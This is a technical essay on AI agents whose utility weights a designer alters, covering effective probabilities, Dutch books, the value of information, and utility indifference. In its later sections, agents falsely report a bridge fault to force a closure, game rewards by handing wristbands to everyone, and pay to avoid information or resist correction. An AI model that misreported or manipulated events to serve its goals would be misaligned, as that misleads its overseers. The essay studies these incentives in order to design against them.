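Only the designer counts the bet as a loss. By the changed agent's own goals, dividing its wealth two to one scores ln(4/3) + ½ · ln(2/3), or about +0.085, while an even split scores zero. An agent that really believed the probability was 2/3 would expect the same bet to score 0.057. This fits Kelly's result, which *optimal gambling strategies when testing by betting*, in ERCIM News, gives as follows: the best growth rate at even odds is the divergence between the biased coin and a fair one. The changed agent's score is 1.5 times as large because Z, the sum of the products of probability and weight, is 1.5.

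That loss is an average, and the agent may come out ahead on any one toss. A sure loss requires a set of bets that the agent finds acceptable one by one but that together cost it money whatever happens. Philosophers call such a set a Dutch book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the theorem that anyone whose betting prices violate the axioms of probability is vulnerable to one. In 1955, John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse, that no finite set of bets at prices obeying the axioms guarantees a loss.

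Fixed weights produce prices that obey the probability axioms. With an even chance and a weight of 2 on X, the agent pays at most 2/3 for a ticket on X and 1/3 for a ticket on not X, so it pays at most 1 for a pair that returns 1. More generally, the agent accepts a bet only if its average gain under the effective probabilities is zero or more, so any set of bets it accepts also has an average gain of zero or more. A set that lost money in every state would have a negative average, so the agent never accepts one.

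An agent with a weight of zero on heads is also safe from sure loss, but it is indifferent about giving away tickets on heads, which can cost it money and can never earn it any.

The weights must be attached to states, regardless of what the agent bets on. If a designer instead doubled the agent's utility in whichever event it had bet on, the agent would pay up to 2/3 for a ticket on X and up to 2/3 for a ticket on not X. It could therefore spend 4/3 on the two tickets and get back only 1.

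Dutch book arguments usually assume that a person's betting prices match their degrees of belief. Baccelli notes that state-dependent utility complicates these arguments, and the changed agent is a clear example. Its betting prices are coherent but differ from its probabilities, so checking for sure losses would not reveal that anyone had altered its goals.

### Changing the weights partway through

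Suppose an agent with its original goals sells a ticket on X for 1/2. The designer then doubles the agent's utility in X, and the agent buys an identical ticket for 2/3. The tickets cancel out, so it loses 1/6 whether or not X happens. It has made the same trades as someone who raised their probability for X from 1/2 to 2/3 without any evidence.

The philosopher David Lewis used a sure loss of this kind to argue that people should revise their probabilities by Bayes' rule. His argument also covers a change that might not happen. Suppose the designer will double the agent's utility in X if an alarm sounds, and the alarm has an even chance of sounding, independent of X. Beforehand, the agent sells a ticket on X for 1/2, with the sale void if the alarm stays silent. It also pays 1/12 for a side ticket worth 1/6 if the alarm sounds. Both prices are fair by its original goals. If the alarm stays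 silent, the agent loses the 1/12 it paid for the side ticket. If the alarm sounds, it buys back the first ticket for 2/3, losing 1/6, and collects 1/6 from the side ticket, so its total loss is again 1/12.

The designer can prevent this by fixing all the weights at the start. For example, the agent's utility function could give X a weight of 4/3 and not X a weight of 2/3 if the alarm sounds, and use a weight of 1 in all other cases. After an alarm, the agent would pay up to 2/3 for a ticket on X, as before. But even before the alarm, it would have required at least 2/3 for the ticket that is void without an alarm, so it would not have sold one for 1/2. Weights of 2 and 1 would also avoid the sure loss, but the agent would then bet on the alarm as if the alarm had a probability of 0.6.

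Philosophers disagree about whether a sure loss spread over time shows that something is wrong with the person who suffers it. Bas van Fraassen pointed out that Lewis's strategy works only if the person has decided in advance how they will depart from Bayes' rule. The designer's plan settles this for a changed agent, and anyone who learns of the plan can exploit the agent.

David Christensen made a more basic objection, that any two people with different probabilities are open to the same trick, and nobody thinks the pair irrational. *How to lose your memory without losing your money* (Bradley, 2024) explains Christensen's reasoning that one person at two times is no different. Someone who thinks tomorrow has an even chance of being cloudy might pay £5 for a ticket that returns £10 if it is not. The next day they look at the sky, raise their probability of cloud to 0.9, and pay £9 for a ticket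 that returns £11 if it is cloudy. All they did was learn something, but they lose £3 if it is cloudy and £4 if it is not.

Bradley replies that if the learner had known on the first day which bet they would accept on the second, they would have worked out that their later, better-informed self expected clouds, and would have refused the first bet. The trick works on someone who knows about both bets only if neither self defers to the other. Bradley's examples are a drug that makes people expect clouds and a conversion that leads someone to read the same evidence differently.

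A change of goals resembles the conversion. The earlier and later agents assign the same probability to X, so neither has anything to learn from the other, and their prices stay different even when they know about both bets.

Other philosophers reject the arguments more broadly. In *Diachronic Rationality*, Maher (1992) rejects as fallacious the argument that a person's present probabilities must match those they expect to have later. But he still thinks it irrational, under suitable conditions, to carry out a shift that breaks this rule. *Diachronic Dutch book arguments* (2012) concludes that we should reject all such arguments, including Lewis's, because no good test separates the sound ones from the rest. Critics also complain that the arguments assume people are certain what their own probabilities are. Zollman and Dorst (2024), in *Reflection, Introspection, and Book*, trace this dispute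 to whether people without such certainty can still be relied on to act on their probabilities.

The designer doesn't need to decide whether the agent is irrational. The agent found each trade acceptable at the time, but the original utility function is the standard for all of them, and by that standard the agent has lost 1/6 and received nothing in return.

An agent that foresees the change may try to protect itself. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, describes several strategies for people who expect their preferences to change, such as someone who wants five minutes on social media but knows that after logging on they will want thirty. A sophisticated chooser predicts what they will do later and plans around it. Such an agent would refuse to sell at 1/2 if only those who had sold would be offered the chance to buy at 2/3. A chooser can also bind themselves, like someone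 who pays for an app that logs them off. By its original goals, the agent expects to lose 1/6 by buying at 2/3, so it would pay any smaller amount to be unable to buy. A resolute chooser sticks to the earlier plan. Pettigrew doubts that old preferences should override new ones in this way, and a designer would also have a practical objection, because a resolute agent would keep acting on the goals the designer had tried to replace.

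### What the agent bets with

The agent bets according to its effective probabilities only if it stakes and wins something whose utility the weights multiply. Suppose a system values both research results and spare computing time, and its designer makes results, but not computing time, worth twice as much if X happens. With an even chance of X, the system will give up at most 2/3 of a result for a ticket that returns one result if X happens, but at most half an hour of computing time for a ticket that returns an hour if X happens. The first bet implies that X has a probability of 2/3 and the second implies 1/2, so no single belief about X fits both.

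Bets that trade hours for results can be worse for the designer. Suppose an hour and a result are worth the same under the original utility function, X has a probability of one half, and a ticket yields one result if X occurs. The changed system counts results in X double but counts hours as before, so it will give up a whole hour for the ticket. With a weight of 3, it would give up an hour and a half for a prize that is never worth more than one hour. The designer then loses whether or not X occurs, although the trade is fair by the system's own goals.

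Effective disbelief disappears in the same way if an agent's winnings are worthless on heads but the money it spends still matters, because the agent will then pay no more than 1/2 for a ticket on tails. Armstrong and O'Rourke avoid the problem by defining reward over a complete history, which they describe as non-standard but necessary for some of their methods. On heads, the constant then replaces the total reward, including any price paid before the toss.

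### Stakes the agent already has

Even an unchanged agent's prices can differ from its probabilities if its wealth already depends on the event. Suppose a merchant with logarithmic utility thinks a flood has an even chance, and will have $50,000 if it comes and $100,000 if it doesn't. Another dollar is worth twice as much to the merchant after a flood, so the merchant will pay up to 67 cents for a note that pays a dollar if the flood comes. That is the same price an agent with a weight of 2 would pay if its wealth didn't depend on the flood.

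Kadane and Winkler (1988), in *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities*, studied this effect in three ways of getting a probability from an expert. The first finds the price the expert puts on a promissory note like the merchant's. The second uses a scoring rule, which pays experts according to how close their stated probability comes to what happens. The third compares a bet on the event with a lottery with known chances.

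All three methods give the expert's real probability if utility is linear in money. If utility is curved but the expert has no other stakes in the event, the lottery still gives the real probability, while the note and the scoring rule only approach it as the payments shrink towards zero. With both curved utility and other stakes, any of the three can give the wrong probability.

Neither comparing a bet with a lottery nor using a scoring rule removes the effect of a weight. If X has an even chance, an agent with a weight of 2 on X and otherwise linear utility values a ticket that pays a prize if X happens the same as a lottery with a 2/3 chance of that prize. If a scoring rule penalises the agent by the square of its error, its best report of the probability of X is also 2/3.

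So if a designer rewards the agent for accurate forecasts with points that count towards its weighted goal, the agent will report its effective probability. To get the 1/2 the agent actually believes, the designer has to use a reward whose value the weights don't change.

Existing stakes can also exaggerate or hide a weight. If the designer put a weight of 2 on the flood and the merchant's wealth stayed as it was, the two factors would multiply to 4 and the top price would rise to 80 cents. If the holdings were reversed, so that the merchant was richer after a flood, the factors would cancel out and the price would be 50 cents. The agent with the matching false belief would quote the same prices in both cases if it had the same holdings, but an observer could no longer read either agent's effective probability off the price.

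Kadane and Winkler found extreme distortions in an example of a market at equilibrium. The agent that divided its wealth at fair odds shows how they can arise. Once it has placed its bets, it stands to have 4/3 if X happens and 2/3 if not, so another dollar is worth half as much to it if X happens as it is if X doesn't. This exactly offsets the weight of 2, so the agent would pay 1/2, the market price, for one more small ticket, and someone who tested it at that point would find nothing unusual.

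### Trading with an unchanged agent

Two agents can agree that X has an even chance and still want to bet on it. If one has a weight of 2 on X and the other is unchanged, both gain from trading a bet that pays 1 if X happens, at any price between 1/2 and 2/3. At 0.6, the changed agent's average gain by its own goals is ½ · 2 · 0.4 − ½ · 0.6 = 0.1, and the seller also gains 0.1 on average. People who bet because their beliefs differ may stop once they have compared their evidence, but these two agents have no disagreement to resolve, so they will go on trading.

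People who buy insurance also pay more than they get back on average, but they really need the money after a loss, whereas the changed agent only has altered goals.

Suppose both agents have logarithmic utility and wealth of 1, and can bet only with each other. Supply meets demand at a price of 7/12 for X, halfway between 1/2 and 2/3. The changed agent ends up with 8/7 if X happens and 4/5 if it doesn't, while the unchanged agent ends up with 6/7 or 6/5. By the original utility, the changed agent's expected log wealth falls by 0.045 and the unchanged agent's rises by 0.014, a difference of 0.059, which is again the divergence. If they repeat the bet many times, the unchanged agent ends up with nearly all the money, and the price moves towards 1/2.

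An outsider who knows the weights can do better than either of them by buying tickets from the unchanged agent at 0.52 and selling them to the changed one at 0.65, which earns 0.13 per ticket whether or not X happens. Bradley describes the same go-between for two people with different beliefs, each willing to pay a small fee to bet against the other. Without an unchanged agent to buy from, the outsider can still sell tickets at just under 2/3, but bears the risk that X happens. To be sure of a profit from the changed agent alone, the outsider would have to know when the designer was going to alter its weights.

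An outsider who knows the weights can also work out the agent's beliefs from its bets. If the agent will pay up to 2/3 for a ticket on X, the outsider can divide the odds of 2 to 1 by the weight of 2 to recover the even odds it believes in, provided that the agent has no other stakes in X. Someone who doesn't know about the weight and takes the 2/3 as a forecast will overpay for tickets on X, just as the agent does. Professional gamblers make a rougher correction of this kind. In *KellyBench*'s account of horse racing in Hong Kong, Bill Benter combined a computer model's probabilities with those implied by the public's bets, to reduce bias and find horses at good odds.

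## Working out what the changed agent will pay to know

An agent can often learn more about an event before betting on it or preparing for it. The value of information is the expected gain from observing something before choosing. Changing the agent's goals changes how much it will pay for an observation, as well as the prices at which it will bet.

Suppose a system looks after the seedlings in a plant nursery, and X is a frost tonight, which has a probability of 0.5. Protecting the seedlings means a loss of 4. Leaving them unprotected means a loss of 10 if X happens and no loss if it doesn't. With its original goals, the system protects them, because a certain loss of 4 is better than an expected loss of 0.5 × 10 = 5. If it could first find out whether a frost was coming, it would protect them only when necessary, and its expected loss would fall from 4 to 0.5 × 4 = 2. Perfect information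 is worth 4 − 2 = 2 to it.

### Good's theorem

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that an agent maximising expected utility never expects to do worse by making a free observation before it chooses. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the idea to an unpublished note by Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson. Savage also proved a version of the result.

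The proof splits each act's expected utility according to what the agent might observe. For an observation e and an act f, write

g(e, f) = P(s₁) · P(e | s₁) · u(f(s₁)) + P(s₂) · P(e | s₂) · u(f(s₂)) + …

An agent that chooses before observing must use the same act for every observation, so it picks the act with the largest total g(e₁, f) + g(e₂, f) + … An agent that observes first can pick the act with the largest g(e₁, f) after e₁, the largest g(e₂, f) after e₂, and so on. Its total cannot be smaller, because it could still pick the same act every time. In the nursery, protecting contributes −2 from the nights with frost and −2 from those without, while not protecting contributes −5 and 0. The best single act is to protect, which gives −4. Protecting only on the nights with frost gives −2 + 0 = −2.

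In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow compare this to income tax. If each American state adopts the tax system that maximizes its own residents' total income, the national total is at least as high as it would be under any single system applied everywhere.

The observation has positive value only if it might change what the agent does. *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information* (2019) shows that the value is positive exactly when some act that was optimal beforehand stops being optimal after at least one possible result. This value is an average, calculated with the agent's probabilities before it looks. A particular result can still leave the agent worse off, as when a racing tip persuades someone to back a losing horse.

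The theorem requires that the observation use no money, time or other resources, and that it leave the facts as they were. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, illustrates the second condition with a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry for Abbott and checks that it is dry by lighting it. The agent must also be sure that it will update by Bayes' rule and then choose the best act by its new probabilities. Agents that follow other decision rules need to be free to ignore what they learn. According to *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026), free information can harm an agent that judges acts by the worst of several probabilities, if the agent has to act on that information.

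Ahmed and Salow question a less obvious assumption, that an agent can always tell what evidence it has received. They imagine an unmarked clock with one hand and sixty possible positions, which an observer can read only to within one position. If the hand is at 52, the observer learns that it is at 51, 52 or 53. Two of those numbers are odd, so the observer pays 60 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if the hand is at an odd number, and loses. If the hand is at an odd number, the observer bets on even and also loses. Someone who expects to bet this way should refuse a free look at the clock. Philosophers dispute whether perception works like this, and a system that can look up its exact sensor reading would not have this problem.

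### The price after a goal change

Good's proof allows utility to depend on the state, so it also covers an agent with fixed weights, as long as we judge the results by its changed goals. By the conversion formula, the changed agent's expected utility for any plan, such as "look, then protect if a frost is coming", is Z · EU_q(plan) + B. B is the same with or without the observation, so it cancels when we subtract one expected utility from the other. This leaves

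value of information to the changed agent = Z × its value to the agent with the matching false belief

Suppose the designer gives frost a weight of 1/9. Z is 0.5 × 1/9 + 0.5 × 1 = 5/9, and the effective probability of frost is 0.1. An agent that believed this would expect to lose 1 by leaving the seedlings unprotected, or 0.4 if it could first find out whether frost was coming, so the information would be worth 0.6 to it. The information is worth 5/9 × 0.6, or about 0.33, to the changed system.

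How much the system will pay depends on what it pays with. If the weights scale the price as they do the other losses, a price of t counts as only 5/9 · t, and the system will pay up to 0.6, just like the agent with the false belief. If the price is in something the weights don't affect, such as spare computing time, the system will pay only up to 0.33. Someone who assumed the system had ordinary goals would then infer from this limit that it gave frost a probability of about 0.056, but would infer 0.1 from its bets on frost with weighted stakes.

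Without the information, the system leaves the seedlings unprotected, and its expected loss is 5 by the original utility. With the information, it makes the same choices as the original system, and its expected loss falls to 2. Informing it is therefore worth 3 to the designer, but the system will pay only a fifth of that if the weights scale the price, and a ninth if they don't. If a test costs 1, the designer would want the system to buy it, but the system will refuse.

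At a weight of zero, the system pays nothing for the test, and giving it the result may not help, because even if it knows a frost is certain, it is indifferent about protecting the seedlings. The designer gains 3 if the system breaks such ties in favour of protection, and nothing if it never does.

We can't tell from what an agent will pay for tests whether its beliefs or its goals are unusual. *Can One Hear the Shape of a Decision Problem?* (Whitmeyer, 2024) proved that a finite number of comparisons between tests can determine how much utility an agent would gain from any test. But any prior that gives every state a positive probability can produce those same gains if we pair it with a suitable state-dependent utility function.

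### Which events the agent checks

An agent values a test most when it is close to switching decisions. The nursery system protects the seedlings when its effective probability of frost is above 0.4. For an agent that believes the probability is q, perfect information is worth 6q when q is below 0.4 and 4(1 − q) when q is above it, so the value peaks at 2.4 when q = 0.4. The prices in the table are for a system whose weights also scale the price.

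| Probability of frost | Weight on frost | Effective probability | Choice without information | Most the system will pay | Value to the designer of informing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | Protect | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1/9 | 0.1 | Don't protect | 0.6 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 9 | 0.9 | Protect | 0.4 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | Don't protect | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 0.25 | Don't protect | 1.5 | 0.6 |
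| 0.1 | 9 | 0.5 | Protect | 2 | 3.6 |

When frost has an even chance, a low weight on it makes the system check too little. When frost is unlikely, a weight of 3 makes it check too much, since it will pay up to 1.5 for information worth 0.6. But a higher weight does not always make the system check more. With a weight of 9 and an even chance of frost, the system is so inclined to protect the seedlings that it sees little point in checking first. When frost is unlikely, the same weight makes the system willing to pay more than an unchanged system would. That is still less than the information is worth to the designer, because without it the system protects the seedlings every night.

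With a weight of zero, the system places no value on a warning that matters only if there is a frost. No result would make another choice better by the system's own goals, so the warning doesn't meet the condition for positive value. The system would let a frost alarm's battery run flat rather than buy a new one, or swap the alarm for anything slightly useful. It would still look after a thermometer that it used to decide when to open the vents on hot days, and the designer might also get frost warnings from that thermometer.

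Even free information can make things worse for the designer, because Good's theorem guarantees only that the changed agent won't expect to do worse by its own goals. Suppose frost has a probability of 0.9 and a weight of 1/9. The effective probability is 0.5, so the system protects the seedlings at a cost of 4. The designer then installs a free alarm that sounds before five in nine frosts and never when there is no frost, so it sounds half the time overall.

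If the alarm stays silent, the probability of frost is still 0.8, and an unchanged system would protect the seedlings. The changed system's effective probability falls to 4/13, or about 0.31, so it leaves them unprotected. The alarm therefore raises the expected loss under the original utility from 4 to 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 8 = 6, while lowering it under the changed system's own goals from 0.8 to about 0.67. A perfect alarm could not cause this harm, because with positive weights the system agrees with the designer about what to do once it knows whether there will be a frost.

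### What the agents forecast

The changed system and the system with the matching false belief buy the same tests if the weights scale the price, but they expect different results. Suppose frost has a probability of 0.5 and a weight of 1/9, and a test gives the right answer nine times in ten whether or not a frost is coming. The changed system expects a positive result with probability 0.5, while the system that believes frost has a probability of 0.1 expects one with probability 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. After a positive result, both act as if frost had a probability of 0.5 and protect the seedlings.

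Over a hundred such nights, about 50 positive results occur. The changed system predicts about 50, while the system with the false belief predicts 18. A manager who orders frost covers based on the second system's forecasts will run short. The agent that Armstrong and O'Rourke describe can still accurately forecast events that it ignores when it acts, as long as any reward for forecasting lies outside the weighted goal.

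The difference also matters if a system keeps training its model of the world on what it observes. Training corrects wrong predictions, so if the system predicts 18 positive results and observes 50, training will probably raise its estimate of how common frosts are and gradually undo the designer's change.

If the designer prevents this by fixing the probability of frost at 0.1, the system has to explain the extra positive results some other way, perhaps by deciding that the test is unreliable. To account for 50 positive results in a hundred, it would have to believe that the test wrongly predicts frost on about 46% of frost-free nights, instead of 10%. A positive result would then raise its probability of frost only to 0.09/0.5 = 0.18, which is too low to make it protect the seedlings. It would no longer behave like the system with the changed goals, which has no surprising results to explain.

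But the changed system may also end up with a poor model of frosts because it will not pay much to learn about them. If each test costs 1 and nothing else shows whether there was a frost, the system never learns how common frosts are, and its forecasts never improve. The designer can avoid this by collecting the data separately or by giving the system a separate reward for accurate predictions.

### Paying to avoid information

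An agent that meets the conditions of Good's theorem may be indifferent to a free test, but it has no reason to pay to avoid one. People sometimes do pay. *Information Avoidance* (Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein, 2017) describes an experiment in which 5% of participants gave up $10 to avoid learning whether they had one type of herpes virus, and 16% did so for the type that most considered more serious.

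Golman and his colleagues argue that people get pleasure or distress from their beliefs, as well as from what happens to them. The theorem doesn't apply here, because the observation itself affects how well off the person is. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, gives the milder example of someone choosing between a crime novel and a biography, who would rather not learn who the villain is before deciding. An artificial agent could have a similar motive. *Subjective functions* (2025) describes a model in which agents that overestimate how well things will go avoid information because it might correct their optimism.

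An agent's refusal to look at information is weaker evidence about its goals than its willingness to pay for it. *Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues), a meta-analysis of 33,603 decisions, found that 40% of participants avoided easily available information about how their choices affected others. Some may have wanted an excuse to be selfish, but someone who gave no weight to others would also have no use for the information.

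Huntington's disease, an inherited brain disorder, presents a similar puzzle. According to Golman and colleagues, people at risk who don't take the genetic test make much the same life decisions as people who have tested negative. They might think they are unlikely to have the disease, or they might give little weight to what happens if they do. They also tend to underestimate their own risk, which favours the first explanation.

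People may also avoid information because they don't trust themselves to use it well. Golman and his colleagues give the example of nonsmokers who overestimate the dangers of smoking and avoid learning the true risk in case it tempts them to start. An agent that expects its goals to change can have the same reason to avoid information. Suppose the nursery system still has its original goals but knows that the designer will give frost a weight of 1/9 before tonight's decision. If the probability of frost is 0.9, the system will expect the free alarm to raise its loss from 4 to 6, so it would pay up to 2 to have the alarm removed.

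Thinking harder about one's own goals doesn't usually create this problem. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) proves that an agent can expect to gain by refining its values before it acts, assuming that its present valuation of each option equals the valuation it expects to have on average after reflection. A planned change of weights breaks this assumption, because the agent can predict which way its valuations will move.

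Agents may also pay to keep information from others. *The Private and Social Value of Information* (Hirshleifer, 1971) describes a community in which everyone has the same amount of corn now and will have either a large or a small amount next year. If only one person learns which it will be, they can trade at the old prices before anyone else finds out, which raises their expected utility from 9.54 to 10.21. If everybody learns at the same time, prices adjust at once and expected utility stays at 9.54. The news is then worth nothing to the community unless people can still change what they produce.

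Public news can even make everyone worse off by preventing them from insuring one another. Suppose a frost will hit exactly one of two growers, each with an even chance. That grower will earn 50 and the other 150, and both have logarithmic utility. If they agree in advance to share their earnings, each is sure of 100. If a forecast first reveals whose crop will freeze, the lucky grower will refuse to share. Before the forecast, each grower values an uninsured even chance of 50 or 150 the same as a certain 86.6, so each would pay up to 13.4 to delay the forecast until they have signed an agreement. *The Two Faces of Information* describes the same trade-off for a whole economy, where public information helps people prepare for shocks but makes it harder to share the risk.

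Two agents that bet because their goals differ, like the pair that traded a ticket at 0.6, would also both pay something to delay the news until they had traded, because they couldn't make the trade if everyone already knew the result. The designer would prefer the news to come before the trade, because the changed agent loses an average of 0.1 on the trade as measured by the original utility.

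## Checking whether the agent gains by controlling the event or the evidence

The nursery system could buy a frost forecast, but it could not cause or prevent a frost. If an agent can change the probability of an event, putting a weight on that event may give the agent a reason to cause or prevent it, while an agent with the matching false belief may have the opposite reason or none.

### When acts change the probability

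Suppose a system plans deliveries across a river. A day's deliveries are worth 5 when the bridge is open and 3 when it is closed. The designer wants the system to prepare for closures as if their odds were twice as high, so the designer doubles the system's utility on closed days. But the system can report a fault in the bridge, whether or not there is one, and a report raises the probability of a closure from 0.2 to 0.8.

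| Act | Probability of closure | Original goals | Belief in doubled odds | Utility doubled on closed days | Same doubling after subtracting 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | 0.2 | 4.6 | 4.33 | 5.2 | −0.8 |
| Report a fault | 0.8 | 3.4 | 3.22 | 5.8 | −3.2 |

The original system stays silent, and so does a system that believes the odds of a closure after each act are twice their true value. The system with doubled utility reports a fault because a closed day now counts as 6 and an open day still counts as 5.

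The conversion formula explains the difference. Write p_f(s) for the probability of state s if the agent chooses act f. The changed agent's expected utility for f is

Z_f · EU_q(f) + B_f

where Z_f is the sum of the products p_f(s) · w(s), B_f is the expected bonus, and q is the effective probability that follows from p_f. Z now depends on the act. It is 1.2 for staying silent and 1.8 for reporting a fault, and 1.2 × 4.33 is less than 1.8 × 3.22.

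The last column of the table shows why the zero of the utility scale now matters, as Armstrong warned in *Utility vs Probability*. Subtracting 5 from every utility doesn't change the original system's choices, but it makes an open day worth 0 and a closed day worth −2. Doubling the utility of closed days then makes them worth −4, so the resulting system avoids closures. It has the same preferences within each event as the system that reports faults, and would choose the same routes on any given day, but the system that reports faults prefers the bridge to be closed.

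Even the system that avoids closures doesn't behave exactly like the one with the false belief. If the weights scale the price too, it would pay up to 2 to reduce the probability of a closure from 0.8 to 0.2. The system with the false belief, which doubles the odds of a closure, would pay at most 1.11 for the same reduction. An observer can use such moral hazard to tell beliefs from goals, but a designer who wanted only the effects of the false belief has accidentally created an incentive.

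A weight of zero causes the same problem. If the system gets a constant c on closed days, it will report faults when c is above 5 and try to keep the bridge open when c is below 5. A system certain that the bridge will stay open whatever it does has no reason to do either. Armstrong and O'Rourke's equivalence theorem allows any constant only because it assumes the agent cannot influence the event.

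### Making the agent indifferent

Armstrong's remedy, called utility indifference, is to add a constant to the utility in X so that the agent expects the same utility whether or not X happens. For the delivery system with doubled utility, the constant is −1, which lowers the utility of a closed day from 6 to 5. Reporting a fault and staying silent are then equally good for the system.

This removes the incentive to close the bridge, but it doesn't restore the equivalence with a false belief. A system with the false belief still prefers an open bridge, as the designer does. The indifferent system would report a fault for even a tiny benefit, although the report lowers the designer's original utility by 1.2.

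The designer also has to calculate the constant from the agent's own probabilities. Suppose the system has learned of a ferry that the designer doesn't know about, and expects deliveries to be worth 3.2 on a day when the bridge is closed. Doubling that and subtracting 1 gives 5.4, so the system again prefers the bridge closed. A designer can double utilities without knowing what the agent expects, but needs to know it to calculate the constant.

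Even with the right constant, the agent may stop being indifferent when it learns something before the event. In Armstrong's example, someone the agent dislikes may bet on a coin toss. Suppose the agent loses 2 if that person wins, and the person is equally likely to bet on heads or tails. Before the bet, the agent's expected loss is 1 for either outcome, so it doesn't care how the coin lands. Once the person has bet on heads, the agent loses 2 if the coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so it has a reason to interfere with the toss.

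*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) solved this by dividing possible worlds into groups and giving each group its own constant. The groups must be chosen so that nothing the agent could learn before the event would change the relative probabilities of the worlds within a group. In the coin example, the first group contains the worlds where the person bets on heads, and the second contains those where they bet on tails. The first group's constant raises the utility of heads from −2 to 0, and the second's lowers it from 0 to −2, so the agent is indifferent to the toss in both groups.

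But the agent is no longer indifferent to the bet. A bet on heads is worth 0 to the agent and a bet on tails is worth −2, so it will encourage the person to bet on heads, as if the coin were certain to land tails. The agent gains nothing by controlling the toss, but it may try to control other things, such as the bet, for reasons that make sense only if it believes the coin can't land heads.

A designer therefore has to compare the agent's expected utility with and without the event at every point before the event is settled. If the difference at some point is G, the agent gains 0.1 × G from an act that raises the event's probability by 0.1 and changes nothing else.

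### The robot that gives everyone a wristband

In Armstrong and O'Rourke's concert example, the robot that later serves the drinks also hands out the wristbands. So "the visitor has a wristband" is a riggable event, meaning that the agent's policy can change its probability.

Each of the robot's two rewards works for its own job, one at the door and the other at the bar. The door reward consists only of penalties. For a visitor who looks like an adult, the expected penalty is 1/300 for giving a wristband and 2/300 for refusing one, so this reward alone would lead the robot to give wristbands only to people who look old enough. The bar reward leads it to serve only people with wristbands.

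When the robot maximises the sum, each wristband is also worth a point at the bar. If it gives one to everybody, a human takes the wristband away from one visitor in 200. The robot loses a point and the chance to serve a drink only with that visitor, so it averages 199/200 − 1/200 = 0.99 points per visitor. If it were selective, it would average only 1/2 − 1/300 = 149/300.

An equalising constant would work here on an ordinary night. Suppose the designer subtracts a point at the bar whenever the visitor has a wristband. The robot then gets 0 for serving that visitor and loses 1 point for refusing, so it still serves them. But it no longer gains anything from the wristband, so only the penalties matter at the door. If the robot hears before the doors open that the bar has run out of drinks, however, it will refuse wristbands to everyone, because the constant means it loses a point for each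 one it gives out.

Armstrong and O'Rourke instead replace the riggable event with events that the robot cannot influence. Their policy counterfactual defines the new event by what would have happened if the agent had followed a fixed default policy. For the robot, the default is to ask every visitor for identification, and the new event is "the visitor would have had a wristband under that policy". This is true of all adult visitors and no others. The default would be a bad way to run the door, with an expected reward of −1 per visitor, but the robot never has to follow it.

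The bar reward now depends on the visitor's age, which the robot cannot change. The robot gives wristbands and drinks to visitors it thinks are adults. It also has a small incentive to learn visitors' ages. If it gives a wristband to an underage visitor who looks like an adult, a human check may expose the mistake in time for the robot to refuse the drink. This possibility is worth 1/300 of a point for each visitor who looks like an adult.

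No false belief about the visitor's age can reproduce this change, because the change reverses a preference. Serving an adult without a wristband used to lose the robot a point and now earns it one. To act the same way with its original reward, the robot would have to believe that every adult has a wristband and nobody else does, whatever it did at the door. It would soon see people at the bar who contradicted that belief. The robot with the changed reward doesn't need that belief, but it also ignores the actual wristbands, so it would still serve a drunk adult whose wristband a manager had taken away.

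The causal counterfactual lets people keep that kind of control. It uses two unriggable events, "a human checks the visitor and the visitor has valid identification" and "a human checks the visitor and the visitor has none". At the bar, serving a drink earns a point if the first event happened and loses one if the second did. The robot cannot affect a visitor's age or whether a human checks them, so at the door it only tries to avoid penalties.

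At the bar, a human who checks a visitor and finds them underage removes their wristband, so serving someone who still has one can earn the robot a point but not lose one. A visitor without a wristband cannot be an adult whom a human has checked, so serving them can only lose a point. The robot therefore serves everyone with a wristband and no one else, but it gains nothing by handing out more wristbands.

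This works only if neither substitute event can be more probable than the event it stands for, whatever the agent does. The example meets this condition because the human checks would leave checked adults with wristbands even if the robot refused everyone. If a manager could also remove wristbands from drunk adults, the designer would have to add "and the manager leaves the wristband on" to the first event and make sure the robot couldn't influence the manager.

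The causal counterfactual comes close to imitating the false belief that a human will check every visitor. Armstrong and O'Rourke's reward for a robot with that effective belief differs from the causal counterfactual reward only in the deduction for asking for identification, which is 1/100 of a point instead of a whole point. In their example neither robot asks. But if asking originally lost the robot only 0.2 points, the robot that acts as if every visitor will be checked would ask, because it would weigh those points against a 1/3 chance of a penalty, while the causal counterfactual robot would weigh them against a 1/300 chance and not ask.

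The substitute events also make the bar reward very small. After the robot gives a wristband to someone who looks like an adult and no penalty follows, the probability that a human checked that person and found valid identification is 2/299. Serving the drink is therefore worth about 0.007 points. If the effort of serving outweighed this reward, the robot would stop serving.

Another fix uses compensating rewards instead of substitute events. The robot maximises the door reward until the visitor has passed the door, then switches to the bar reward. At the switch, it receives a correction that compensates for the door reward it gives up and subtracts the bar reward it expects. On a normal night, the robot expects a point at the bar from a visitor with a wristband, so the correction subtracts a point. If the bar has run out of drinks, the correction subtracts nothing. The correction serves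 the same purpose as the equalising constant, but uses the robot's own estimate at the moment of the switch.

With this correction, the agent acts as if it believed that its goals would never change. Armstrong proved that such an agent pursues its present utility function until the switch and the new one afterwards, and gains nothing by blocking or hastening the change. However, it will sacrifice anything it is going to value later for a tiny gain now. It also has no reason to preserve the correction, because it expects neither to gain nor to lose if someone deletes it. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest taking away slightly less than the full expected reward, which gives the agent a small reason to keep the correction.

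### When the agent learns its goal

By Good's theorem, an agent has no reason to refuse free evidence if the evidence doesn't change what the agent values. But an agent that learns its goal from people may gain by choosing what to ask, whom to ask, or whether to ask.

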